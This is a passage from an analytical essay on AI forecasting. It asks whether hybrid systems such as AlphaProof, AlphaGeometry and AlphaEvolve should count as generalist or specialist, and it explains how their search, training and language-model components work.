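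*CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, adds to the doubt. In its tests, the design of the search determined whether a fairly small model could beat the results reported for AlphaEvolve, which used stronger models. Versions that showed the model other solutions from the population beat those results, while versions that showed it only a program's own ancestors did not.

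### What later replacement can prove

One objection is that a general model's gold medal in 2025 should not change the status of what AlphaProof did in 2024. If a chatbot learned to play chess at Deep Blue's level, that would not make Deep Blue a general system or its 1997 win part of the history of general AI.

Someone who counts hybrids as general models with tools can accept the point about Deep Blue. Their claim is about what a milestone measured, and a later system that replaces the original is good evidence about that only if it comes soon and is closely related to the model inside the original. Deep Blue had no language model for a later system to be related to. AlphaProof Nexus contains Gemini, which could still prove the same theorems after the builders removed the evolutionary search and the help from AlphaProof. This result comes close to directly measuring which part of the system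 had the ability.

This reply works only for hybrids built on a general model. AlphaGeometry's language model learned only geometry, so its scores cannot be early measurements of a general model's ability. AlphaProof fits the reply almost as poorly, because Gemini's main contribution was translating practice problems. On its own, AlphaProof proved none of the nine theorems that Gemini proved in the simple loop.

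Quick replacement can also mislead, because a company can close the gap by training its general model heavily on the same domain. The special training is still needed, but it becomes part of the general model's training. The result is still a generalist system, but the speed of its crossing would partly reflect the effort put into that domain, as it did for chess programs.

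## Criteria for calling a system generalist or specialist

A third view is that it's better to drop the two labels, describe each milestone on several scales, and use the scales that matter for the forecast at hand. For example, if a general model won an Olympiad medal because of heavy training on mathematics, either label alone would leave out a relevant fact, since the model has a wide range of abilities but its training was partly specialized.

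*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) comes closest to stating this view. It argues that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property", and that reasonable forecasts of an AI agent's impact require knowing how general the agent is. However, the paper is about regulation, not how fast AI crosses human ranges.

### One case, many classes

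The underlying problem is much older than AI. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that a probability is the frequency of something within a class, and saw that any individual belongs to many classes with different frequencies. A fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of fifty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners. These classes have different death rates, and nothing about the person determines which class is the right one. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics.

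For AlphaProof, the narrowest class is something like "systems that join a language model to AlphaZero's learning algorithm and prove theorems in Lean", which has hardly any members. The forecaster has to widen it by dropping part of the description. Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which part to drop, and the answer depends on that choice. The class would consist mostly of chess and Go programs if the forecaster dropped the language model, and mostly of language models if they dropped the search.

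*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the main rivals to the frequency theory of probability have their own versions of the reference class problem. A theory that treats probability as a degree of belief can escape the problem by putting almost no constraints on what people believe, but then it gives no reason to let the resulting numbers guide a decision.

Hájek partly solves the problem by treating conditional probability as basic. The probability that AI crosses some range within ten years, given that hybrids progress like chess programs, doesn't depend on any further choice of reference class. Neither does the probability given that they progress like language models. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which of the two probabilities someone should act on.

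*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can check which ways of grouping them predict best. AI forecasters have much less data to check against, because there have been only a handful of crossings.

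### Definitions of generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems separately on performance and generality. Performance runs from "emerging", around the level of an unskilled human, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman", better than everyone. For generality, a system is either narrow or general. The paper rates AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as superhuman and narrow, and the September 2023 version of ChatGPT as general but only emerging.

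Because performance and generality are rated separately, a superhuman score does not imply breadth. To count as general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks or how many it must pass. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), says that existing tests still miss much of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

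Their table also lists the leading language models of 2023 both as emerging general systems and as competent narrow ones for tasks such as writing short essays and simple code. So "narrow" can describe either a system as a whole or its performance on particular tasks. In the second sense, a general model's Olympiad gold is a narrow achievement by a general system. Marcus made a similar argument about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude.

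Others have added steps between narrow and general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle category, "broad". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate generality from 0 to 5. A system at level 1 handles a single task, at level 2 a family of related tasks such as board games, at level 3 several different domains, at level 4 most human cognitive domains, and at level 5 all of them. They place AlphaGo at 1, Waymo's self-driving car at 2, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at 3.

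They also rate an agent's autonomy, the complexity of its goals and its power to affect its environment. Claude, with its tools and stronger reasoning, scores one step higher than ChatGPT on all three but the same on generality. This fits the generalist view of hybrids fairly well, since a scaffold can greatly change what a model gets done without making it narrower.

AlphaEvolve is hard to place on this scale. It seems to fit level 2, where tasks share a common structure and type of objective, because every AlphaEvolve task is a program with a score. But its subjects range from pure mathematics to data-centre scheduling, which seems closer to level 3.

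Legal rules require a yes-or-no classification. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Because this is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text.

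The guidelines are not binding and allow exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech can pass the rule of thumb and still not be general-purpose. A chess model with ten times the threshold amount of training does not qualify, because it generates none of the listed outputs and does only one thing. AlphaProof's network writes Lean, and the Commission counts code as text, so with enough training it could pass the rule of thumb but still not be general-purpose because, like the transcription model, its task is too narrow.

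But the legal definition applies to models, not to the systems people build around them. Gemini is a general-purpose model whether it is used in AlphaEvolve or in a chatbot, so the label doesn't help with the hybrids that are hardest to classify.

### Skill, and how a system came by it

Morris and colleagues argue that AI should be judged by its capabilities, not the processes behind them. That makes sense for describing what a system can do today, but forecasting how soon new abilities will arrive also requires knowing where earlier ones came from.

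Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is evidence of general ability in a person, but not necessarily in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine's developers can instead produce skill by building in their own knowledge or supplying more training data. Chollet's extreme example is little more than a lookup table, which matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. Given unlimited data, it could master any video game with almost no ability to generalize.

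A real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers too. No one at Google DeepMind had seen the 2024 Olympiad problems before, but the company knew what kind of problem to expect and had years of past contests to prepare with.

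Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, offer a formula that separates generality from skill. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system solves. Its capability Ψ and its spread S are

$$\Psi=\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S=\sqrt{2\int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh-\Psi^2},$$

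and its generality is 1/S. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, while another solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10. Both have a capability of 5. The first has a spread of 0, which makes it perfectly general, and the second has a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2. On this definition, a general system is one that doesn't fail at things easier than its best work.

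Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the formula to 48 people and 12 programs solving letter-series puzzles. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of that type and missed easy series of other types.

AlphaProof's 2024 results show the same pattern, since it solved Problem 6, which contestants found hardest, but missed two combinatorics problems that they found easier. AlphaProof might look more general on a scale of difficulty for machines, where Problem 6 may rank much lower. The formula doesn't specify which scale to use. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the most general program under one measure of difficulty was not the most general under another.

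### Five tests

None of these schemes was made for choosing a reference class. Combined with the arguments over hybrids, though, they suggest five questions to ask about any system:

1. How many kinds of task can it do as built? The AI Act and *Levels of AGI* both rely on breadth, and Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators should measure breadth and reliability across tasks instead of "intelligence".
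2. How much of its training was specific to the milestone's domain? This is skill bought with data, in Chollet's terms.
3. How much human work would a new domain take? This covers the skill that developers buy with their own knowledge.
4. How much worse does it get if someone removes the specialized part? Engineers call such an experiment an ablation.
5. How much better does it get if someone swaps in a stronger base model?

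The table gives rough answers for six systems. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from a system's design, not experimental results.

| System | Breadth as built | Domain training | Work for a new domain | Loss without the special part | Gain from a stronger base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | one board game per trained program | all | code the rules, retrain | nothing general is left | has no base model |
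| AlphaGeometry | most Olympiad geometry | all | new rule engine, new data, retrain | cannot finish a proof without its rule engine | unclear, since its model learned only geometry |
| AlphaProof | mathematics written in Lean | millions of problems | new formal language and verifier, retrain | probably large | unclear, since a new model would need the same training |
| FunSearch | problems that a short, scorable program can solve | none on the target problem | write a scoring program | probably large | none from larger models |
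| AlphaEvolve | the same, with longer programs | none on the target problem | write a scoring program | similar systems point both ways | yes |
| General model in a simple loop | whatever the model can do | rarely published | connect a verifier | loses the feedback, keeps its breadth | large in software tests |

### Where the tests disagree

AlphaZero and AlphaGeometry look like specialists under almost any interpretation of the table, and the general model looks like a generalist under most. Whether the other three systems count as generalists or specialists depends on which column a forecaster cares about.

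AlphaProof would fall somewhere between generalist and specialist if breadth were the only criterion, because Lean can express far more mathematics than AlphaGeometry's language can. But its training makes it much closer to the chess programs.

FunSearch looks almost the same as AlphaEvolve on domain training and human work, and both can take on a wide range of problems. But FunSearch gained nothing from larger language models, so a forecaster could reasonably call it general and still leave it out of a data series meant to track how fast general models improve.

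Training can mislead in the other direction for general models, because a small share of a huge run is still a lot of training. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ operations and uses 2% of them on competition mathematics. That 2% comes to 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twenty times the Commission's threshold for a whole general-purpose model. The share is the better guide to whether the model is narrow, while the absolute amount better indicates how much the crossing cost, and so whether it would happen as fast in a domain with less funding.

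The amount of human work needed depends on the domain as well as the system. For example, AlphaEvolve can look like a generalist in mathematics but be close to useless in a field where nobody can write the scoring program.

Removing the specialized part of a system is hard because someone first has to decide which part that is. Taking Lean away from a general model would also hurt its formal proofs, but that would not make the model a specialist. The fairest comparison keeps the same base model, verifier and budget, and replaces only the elaborate machinery with a simple loop. AlphaProof Nexus looks fairly general in a comparison close to this one, since the simple loop proved the same nine theorems.

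The right tests depend on the forecast. Breadth and human work matter most for predicting whether fast progress in mathematics will carry over to another field. Seeing what happens when engineers remove parts of a hybrid or swap its base model is more useful for predicting when general models will catch up with it.

### Choosing the convenient answer

One objection to using five tests is that forecasters can pick whichever one supports the answer they want. Someone who expects rapid progress can point to AlphaEvolve's breadth, and someone who doesn't can point to the scoring programs that people have to write for it. If the only options were "generalist" and "specialist", a forecaster would at least have to choose one and defend it.

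This complaint is fair, and averaging makes the problem worse. In the invented example near the start, the forecast for the next hybrid was 25 years if hybrids were specialists and 4 years if they were generalists. Calling hybrids "half generalist" and averaging the two gives 14.5 years. Calling them 80% generalist gives 8.2 years, and by adjusting the weight a forecaster can get any answer from 4 to 25 years. Both averages are also implausible, because every past case in that example took either 6 years or less, or 20 years or more.

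Graded scales offer more opportunities to cheat than two labels do, though with two labels someone still has to decide which one a hybrid gets. The best protection is to fix the rule before looking at when systems crossed each milestone, and then apply it to every system. For example, a forecaster could decide in advance to count any system with heavy training in the milestone's domain as a specialist for that milestone. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry would then count as specialists, like chess programs, but AlphaEvolve would not. A general model that won Olympiad gold might also count as a specialist for that milestone, which some supporters of the rule would not want.

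The rule could in principle be chosen statistically. In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed picking reference classes with Akaike's information criterion, a formula that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for every extra parameter. According to a University of Kent blog on the proposal, its main attraction was that practitioners would all choose between classes in the same way. With so few recorded crossings, however, it would be hard to justify even two classes with the formula, let alone five scales.

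A forecaster who can't defend choosing one class can follow Hájek and give a conditional forecast for each, along with the odds of each condition. The forecast might be 25 years if hybrids progress like chess programs and 4 years if they progress like general models. Readers who disagree with the odds can change them without redoing the forecasts. Tests that remove parts or swap the base model leave the least room for choosing a convenient answer, because anyone with access to the system can run them and publish the results.

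## AlphaGo and AlphaProof compared

In one such test in 2017, the developers of AlphaGo Zero removed the program's search and measured how much weaker it played. The result is useful for judging AlphaProof, which took most of its methods from the Go programs but got its practice problems from elsewhere.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The first AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the program's two neural networks. The policy network took a board position and gave each move a probability. It learned first by predicting the moves of human experts and then by reinforcement learning. The value network estimated who would win from a position and learned from games the policy network had played against itself.

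AlphaGo combined its policy and value networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the tree doesn't yet contain. The program evaluates that position and updates its estimate for every move on the path to it. The policy network steers the simulations towards plausible moves. The value network evaluates a position without finishing the game, although this early version of AlphaGo also played quick games to the end and used their results. A stronger version with much the same design beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

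AlphaGo Zero needed no human games. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the value, and its weights started out random. It learned by self-play, in a loop:

1. For each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations guided by the current network, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. It plays a move, favoring the ones that the simulations visited most.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
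4. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search, and its value estimates closer to the actual results.
5. The improved network guides the next round of games.

Step 4 minimizes the quantity

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where v is the network's estimate for a position, z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), **p** holds the network's move probabilities and **π** those of the search. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The loop works because a network with search usually picks better moves than the same network alone, so the search keeps supplying targets a little above the network's current level. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

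AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed the parts that relied on the symmetry of the Go board and used almost identical settings for all three games. They still trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random weights. The chess copy overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, generating games in parallel. In the match that followed, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

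### How the search chooses a move

At each step down the tree, AlphaGo Zero follows the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\left[Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\right]$$

Here, s is the position and a is a move. Q is the average evaluation from the simulations that included that move, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term is a bonus for moves with high P and low N, and the constant c sets the size of the bonus.

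Suppose that a position has only two legal moves, that c is 1, and that the search has run 36 simulations.

| Move | Times tried (N) | Average evaluation (Q) | Network's probability (P) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 6 / 30 = 0.12 | 0.62 |
| B | 7 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 6 / 8 = 0.30 | 0.70 |

The search tries B next, although A looks better so far. If that simulation returns −0.4, B's average falls to 0.30 and its bonus to 0.27, for a score of 0.57, and the search goes back to A. The bonuses shrink as the counts grow, so the evaluations matter more in a long search.

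### Playing without search

The finished AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds a move. When Silver and colleagues had its network play the most probable move without lookahead, the rating was 3,055. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four. If the scale holds over a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the full program.

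The bare network was about as strong as the AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144. *Truth from Zero*, a 2017 post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, puts the full program over 1,500 points above the best human players. Search therefore seems to account for the program's entire lead over people. This fits Redwood Research's suspicion that AlphaGo Zero's climb through the human range would have looked much more ordinary without search, though the test covered only the finished program, not its rate of improvement.

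Chess networks have since become very strong without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer, the type of network that language models use, trained to imitate the judgements of Stockfish 16. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), this transformer has 270 million parameters and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It fell short of Stockfish, and its developers claimed grandmaster strength only against human opponents. The networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained in AlphaZero's way, play even better without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of them won all five of its games against a human rated above 2100.

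However, both kinds of network learned from search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the network that imitates Stockfish as a distillation, meaning that training transferred a search program's ability into a network. Leela's networks learned from games in which search chose the moves. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) summarizes experiments on the board game Hex in which extra computing during training could replace a predictable amount of computing during play.

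A chess network that plays without search is as narrow as Stockfish, which relies on search. General language models are much broader but weaker at chess. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known case of one reaching competition-level chess by reasoning in words. It named OpenAI's o3, which won a 2025 exhibition between such models, as the best of them. Whether a system searches is therefore a poor guide to whether it is a specialist, and AlphaProof's tree search alone is weak evidence that it is one.

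### How AlphaProof works

In Lean, an unfinished proof has one or more goals. Each goal is a statement still to be proved, along with the assumptions the prover may use. The prover issues a command called a tactic, which either settles a goal or replaces it with new ones. AlphaProof treats this as a single-player game. The current goals are the position, a tactic is a move, and the player wins when no goals remain.

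AlphaProof suggests tactics using its own language model, which is separate from Gemini and has 3 billion parameters, according to Hubert and colleagues. The model was first trained on 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It was then briefly trained to imitate human proofs, using 300,000 pairs of a proof state and the tactic a person had used there, taken from the mathlib library. Almost all of its training after that was reinforcement learning.

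Reinforcement learning needs problems to practice on, and people have written far too few in Lean. Google DeepMind started with about one million problems in ordinary language and had its tuned version of Gemini translate them. This produced 80 million formal statements, about 80 per problem, according to a press release from the journal's publisher (Nature Asia, 2025). A mistranslated problem is usually still a usable exercise, because a false statement can be disproved. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements in half of its attempts.

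In self-play the opponent improves along with the player, so the difficulty stays about right. Mathematics has no opponent, so AlphaProof has a component called the matchmaker, which keeps a record of every statement and chooses what to attempt next. Kripner and Straka (2026), who rebuilt the design in *NanoProof*, explain that it favors statements at the edge of the prover's current ability. In AlphaProof's settings, a statement that the prover sometimes proves has a weight of 1, one that it has repeatedly failed to decide has 0.1, and one that it proves every time has 0.001. The matchmaker also increases the amount of search after each failed attempt at a statement, starting at 250 simulations and adding 17% each time, up to 16,000.

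AlphaProof's tree search differs from AlphaGo's in two main ways. First, a tactic can split a goal into several that all need proofs. A proof by induction, for example, has a base case and an inductive step, which the search can work on separately. The hardest part determines how close the whole proof is to finished, so the search concentrates on that part. Second, a tactic is a piece of text, so the number of possible tactics is unlimited. The network proposes six at a time, and may propose more when the search keeps returning to the same state.

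AlphaProof's value network estimates how many steps remain in the proof instead of who will win, as AlphaGo's does. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open prover modelled on AlphaProof, gives the version of PUCT that this requires. It replaces the average evaluation with 0.99 raised to the estimated number of steps remaining after the tactic. A tactic estimated to leave 5 steps scores 0.95 and one estimated to leave 20 scores 0.82, before the bonus for rarely tried moves is added.

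AlphaProof practices on variants of a single hard problem, a form of test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the problem it is trying to solve. This practice uses the same learning loop, again with more search after each failure.

Some of the finished proofs are surprisingly short. One problem at the 2020 Olympiad asks for a proof that

$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d<1$$

when a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and the four numbers add up to 1. AlphaProof needed two tactics. The first applies a theorem about weighted averages from mathlib, and the second passes the remaining inequality to one of Lean's automatic solvers, along with some hints. Choosing that theorem and those hints took skill, but a good part of the work was done by software that people had written for Lean.

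### What more computing bought

Hubert and colleagues report how well AlphaProof did on past Olympiad problems at four levels of computing per problem, measured in TPU-days. A TPU-day is one chip running for one day.

| Computing per problem | Method | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | tree search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | tree search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
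| 50 TPU-days | test-time training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | test-time training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the first. This roughly doubled the success rate in number theory and nearly doubled it in combinatorics, where four in five problems remained unsolved. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay from before the 2025 Olympiad, suggested that AlphaProof might be easier to scale up than other systems because it has a formal verifier. These figures support that for algebra and number theory, but combinatorics would need something other than more computing.

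The table can't show how much test-time training helps compared with a longer search, because the third row uses a different method from the second and 100 times as much computing.

Five hundred TPU-days is a lot of compute for one problem. AlphaZero used about 830 TPU-days of self-play, on first-generation chips, to overtake Stockfish. According to Kripner and Straka, AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning took 80,000 TPU-days, and translating its practice problems took even more, at 100,000.

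The open rebuilds allow cleaner ablations, though of smaller systems. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and tested it on 244 competition problems in Lean, allowing 32 attempts at each. The model solved 62.3% of them after training only to imitate human proofs, and reinforcement learning raised this to 79.9%, or 195 problems. Switching off the value estimates lowered the total by only two problems, and cutting the search from 8,192 simulations to 512 lowered it by seven.

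Reinforcement learning therefore mattered much more than the size of the search in AlphaProof. None of the tests removed search entirely, as the Go test did, and making 32 attempts at each problem may partly make up for a smaller search. The problems were also easier than those AlphaProof became known for solving. But the pattern resembles the one in chess, where training with search produced a network that needed less search afterwards.

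Wang and colleagues also found that, on problems the model could solve at every stage, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, while individual steps grew longer and used Lean's automatic solvers more often. They warn that these shorter proofs require fewer search decisions but not necessarily less computation. Counting proof steps can therefore overstate how much the network has learned to do by itself.

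### The parts side by side

| Part | First AlphaGo | AlphaZero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | moves by human experts | only the rules | 300 billion tokens, then human proofs in Lean |
| Practice material | games against itself | games against itself | about 80 million statements translated by Gemini |
| What keeps it challenging | an equally strong opponent | an equally strong opponent | the matchmaker |
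| Possible moves | points on the board | legal moves | any text that Lean accepts as a tactic |
| Verifier | rules of Go | rules of the game | Lean |
| Training on the problem at hand | none | none | up to 500 TPU-days |
| Breadth | Go | one game per trained copy | mathematics stated in Lean |

AlphaProof is closer to the first AlphaGo than to AlphaZero in that it began by imitating people. Some imitation continued during its main reinforcement learning, where a tenth of the data still came from mathlib. AlphaZero could start without human examples because even a game of Go played with random moves ends with a winner to learn from, whereas random text almost never proves a theorem. Kripner and Straka similarly say that producing valid and varied tactics is hard enough to require supervised training first.

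The verifiers give different kinds of feedback too. When AlphaGo wins a game against itself, the result shows only that one side played better than an equally fallible opponent. A proof that Lean accepts is correct whoever produced it, so it is a more reliable training signal. But a failed attempt in Lean shows very little, because the statement might be false, or true but too hard to prove.

AlphaProof is much broader than AlphaZero in that one trained network handles algebra, number theory and analysis. With the largest compute budget, it solved 64.3% of the analysis problems in a set from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. AlphaZero needed a new training run to go from chess to shogi, a fairly similar game. DeepMind later applied AlphaZero's method beyond board games with AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, but it also had to train a new network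 for that.

### What came from Gemini and what came from Lean

Gemini translated the practice problems and also proposed answers during the 2024 contest. Four of the six problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 2, for example, asks for all pairs of whole numbers with a certain property, and Lean cannot check a proof until someone has stated which pairs those are. A reader quotes the paper's account in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread opened by Wieser (2025), one of AlphaProof's developers. The public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, generated hundreds of candidate answers, and the right one was among them for all four problems.

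Gemini guessed the answer to Problem 5, one of the two combinatorics problems, but AlphaProof never found a proof. Guessing an answer takes some mathematical ability, so Gemini contributed more than translation. But the three problems that AlphaProof solved required proofs that Lean would accept, and AlphaProof learned to find those through reinforcement learning in Lean.

*NanoProof* shows that the prover in this design doesn't need a foundation model inside it, at least at a modest level well short of the Olympiad. Kripner and Straka trained their network from scratch on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from mathlib, and then by reinforcement learning. It solved 50.8% of the same kind of competition problems that Wang and colleagues used, with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. However, the network also trained on about 97,000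 statements that software had already translated into Lean. Kripner and Straka avoided needing a general model partly by using this collection, which other people had made.

### Which label the parts support

Most of the evidence about AlphaProof's own ability supports calling it a specialist. Its base model learned to prove theorems through an enormous amount of practice in one formal language, it can retrain itself for a single problem, and its output is useless outside Lean. It also relies on mathlib and Lean's solvers, which people built for mathematics. Its later role as a tool inside AlphaProof Nexus, where Gemini used it to help with proofs, also fits that description.

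The better arguments for calling AlphaProof a generalist system concern the source of its training. Translating a million problems and guessing the contest answers both required a model that could read ordinary mathematical prose. AlphaProof's single network also covers a range of mathematics, but that is still one subject, and the combinatorics results suggest that its coverage is uneven even there. Its descent from AlphaZero and its use of tree search don't support either label.

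A forecaster could reasonably classify AlphaProof as a specialist, like the chess and Go programs, and still expect later specialists to arrive faster than those did. A chess program can generate unlimited practice from the rules alone. AlphaProof needed 80 million formal statements, and it is hard to see how anyone could have produced them in 2017, when AlphaZero already existed. Better general models removed that obstacle, and they could also remove it in other fields, provided those fields have something like Lean to check the work.

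## AlphaGeometry and what its language model contributed

Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry half a year before AlphaProof's Olympiad result. AlphaGeometry's developers generated its practice problems from random diagrams, so the system needed no general model, whereas AlphaProof needed Gemini to supply its practice problems.

### How the two parts take turns

AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine starts from the facts stated in a problem and applies geometric rules to them, such as the rule that two angles standing on the same arc of a circle are equal. It also does algebra on angles, ratios and lengths. For example, it can deduce b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d. Every new fact may lead to others, so the engine alternates between rules and algebra until it reaches the goal or can deduce nothing more. This usually takes seconds, or at most a few minutes.

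The engine can only reason about points that are already in the diagram, and many proofs need an extra one. When the engine gets stuck, the language model adds a point and the engine runs again. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a proof that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC.

1. The engine runs on the triangle and finds no proof.
2. The language model adds D, the midpoint of BC.
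3. The engine deduces that BD = DC. Triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD, and AB = AC, so all three pairs of sides match and the triangles are congruent.
4. The angles at B and C are therefore equal.

An Olympiad problem may need several extra points, and there are infinitely many to choose from, so AlphaGeometry tries many possibilities in parallel. At each step the model suggests 32 additions to each diagram, and the search keeps the best 512 of the resulting diagrams. The engine does all the proving, using the points the model suggests.

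### A small model trained only on geometry

To make training data, Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random diagrams and had the engine deduce everything it could from each. They then traced each conclusion back to the points its proof used. If a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems, about 9 million of which had such points.

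The language model had 151 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as AlphaProof's, and a vocabulary of 757 tokens. Its developers used a language model architecture but trained it from scratch on these theorems, which were written in a notation for points, lines and circles. By most definitions, then, the first AlphaGeometry contained no foundation model.

Trinh and colleagues also tried a foundation model, GPT-4, in the same role. On their test set of 30 Olympiad problems, the engine alone solved 14. It solved 15 with GPT-4 suggesting the extra points and 25 with the small geometry model suggesting them. GPT-4 on its own solved none.

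### What AlphaGeometry 2 changed

In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe changes to nearly every part of the system. They extended its formal language to cover moving points and linear equations between angles or lengths, which raised the share of Olympiad geometry problems it could express from 66% to 88%. They rewrote the engine, cutting its time on a set of 25 problems from about 20 minutes to 3.4 seconds. They also trained larger language models on 300 million theorems and ran several searches at once that shared any facts they proved.

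The new language models used Gemini's architecture. Google DeepMind described the model in 2024 as "based on Gemini and trained from scratch", so it did not have Gemini's general knowledge. Chervonyi and colleagues also tried a version of Gemini already trained in mathematics, and used Gemini to translate problems from English into the system's formal language.

The table compares both versions with human medallists. The 50-problem set covers all the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, with some split in two. The 30-problem set includes only problems that the first AlphaGeometry could express.

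| | 30-problem set | 50-problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 | 33.9 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| First engine alone | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| Second engine alone | 15 | 16 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, one search | 28 | 38 |
| AlphaGeometry 2, full system | 30 | 42 |

The human figures are approximate. Olympiad graders give up to seven points per problem, and Trinh and colleagues counted a score of four as 0.57 of a problem. Machines got either full credit or none.

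AlphaGeometry looks nearly as good as a gold medallist on the smaller set, but no better than a bronze medallist on the larger one. The larger set is the fairer comparison with human contestants, because they couldn't skip the problems that a program can't express.

Much of the improvement between versions also came from the wider formal language. The first AlphaGeometry solved 27 of the 33 problems it could express, or 82%. At that rate, its successor would have solved 36 of the 44 it could express. If the newly covered problems were about as hard as the others, wider coverage accounts for roughly nine of the 15 extra problems the successor solved.

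### Solvers that manage without a language model

The 14 problems the engine solved alone are a natural baseline for measuring the language model's contribution, but there are other ways to help the engine when it gets stuck. Trinh and colleagues tested hand-written rules for adding points. One rule applies when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, and extends AO beyond O by the same length. With these rules and 250 parallel workers, the engine solved 18 problems.

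Algebraic proofs can avoid extra points altogether. In 1978, the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published a method that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and checks whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. It proves the isosceles triangle result without a midpoint. With B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y), the assumption AB = AC becomes c(c − 2x) = 0, and the claim that the base angles are equal becomes y(c − 2x) = 0. Multiplying the left side of the claim by c gives y times the left side of the assumption, so the claim holds unless c = 0, in which case B and C are the same point and there is no triangle.

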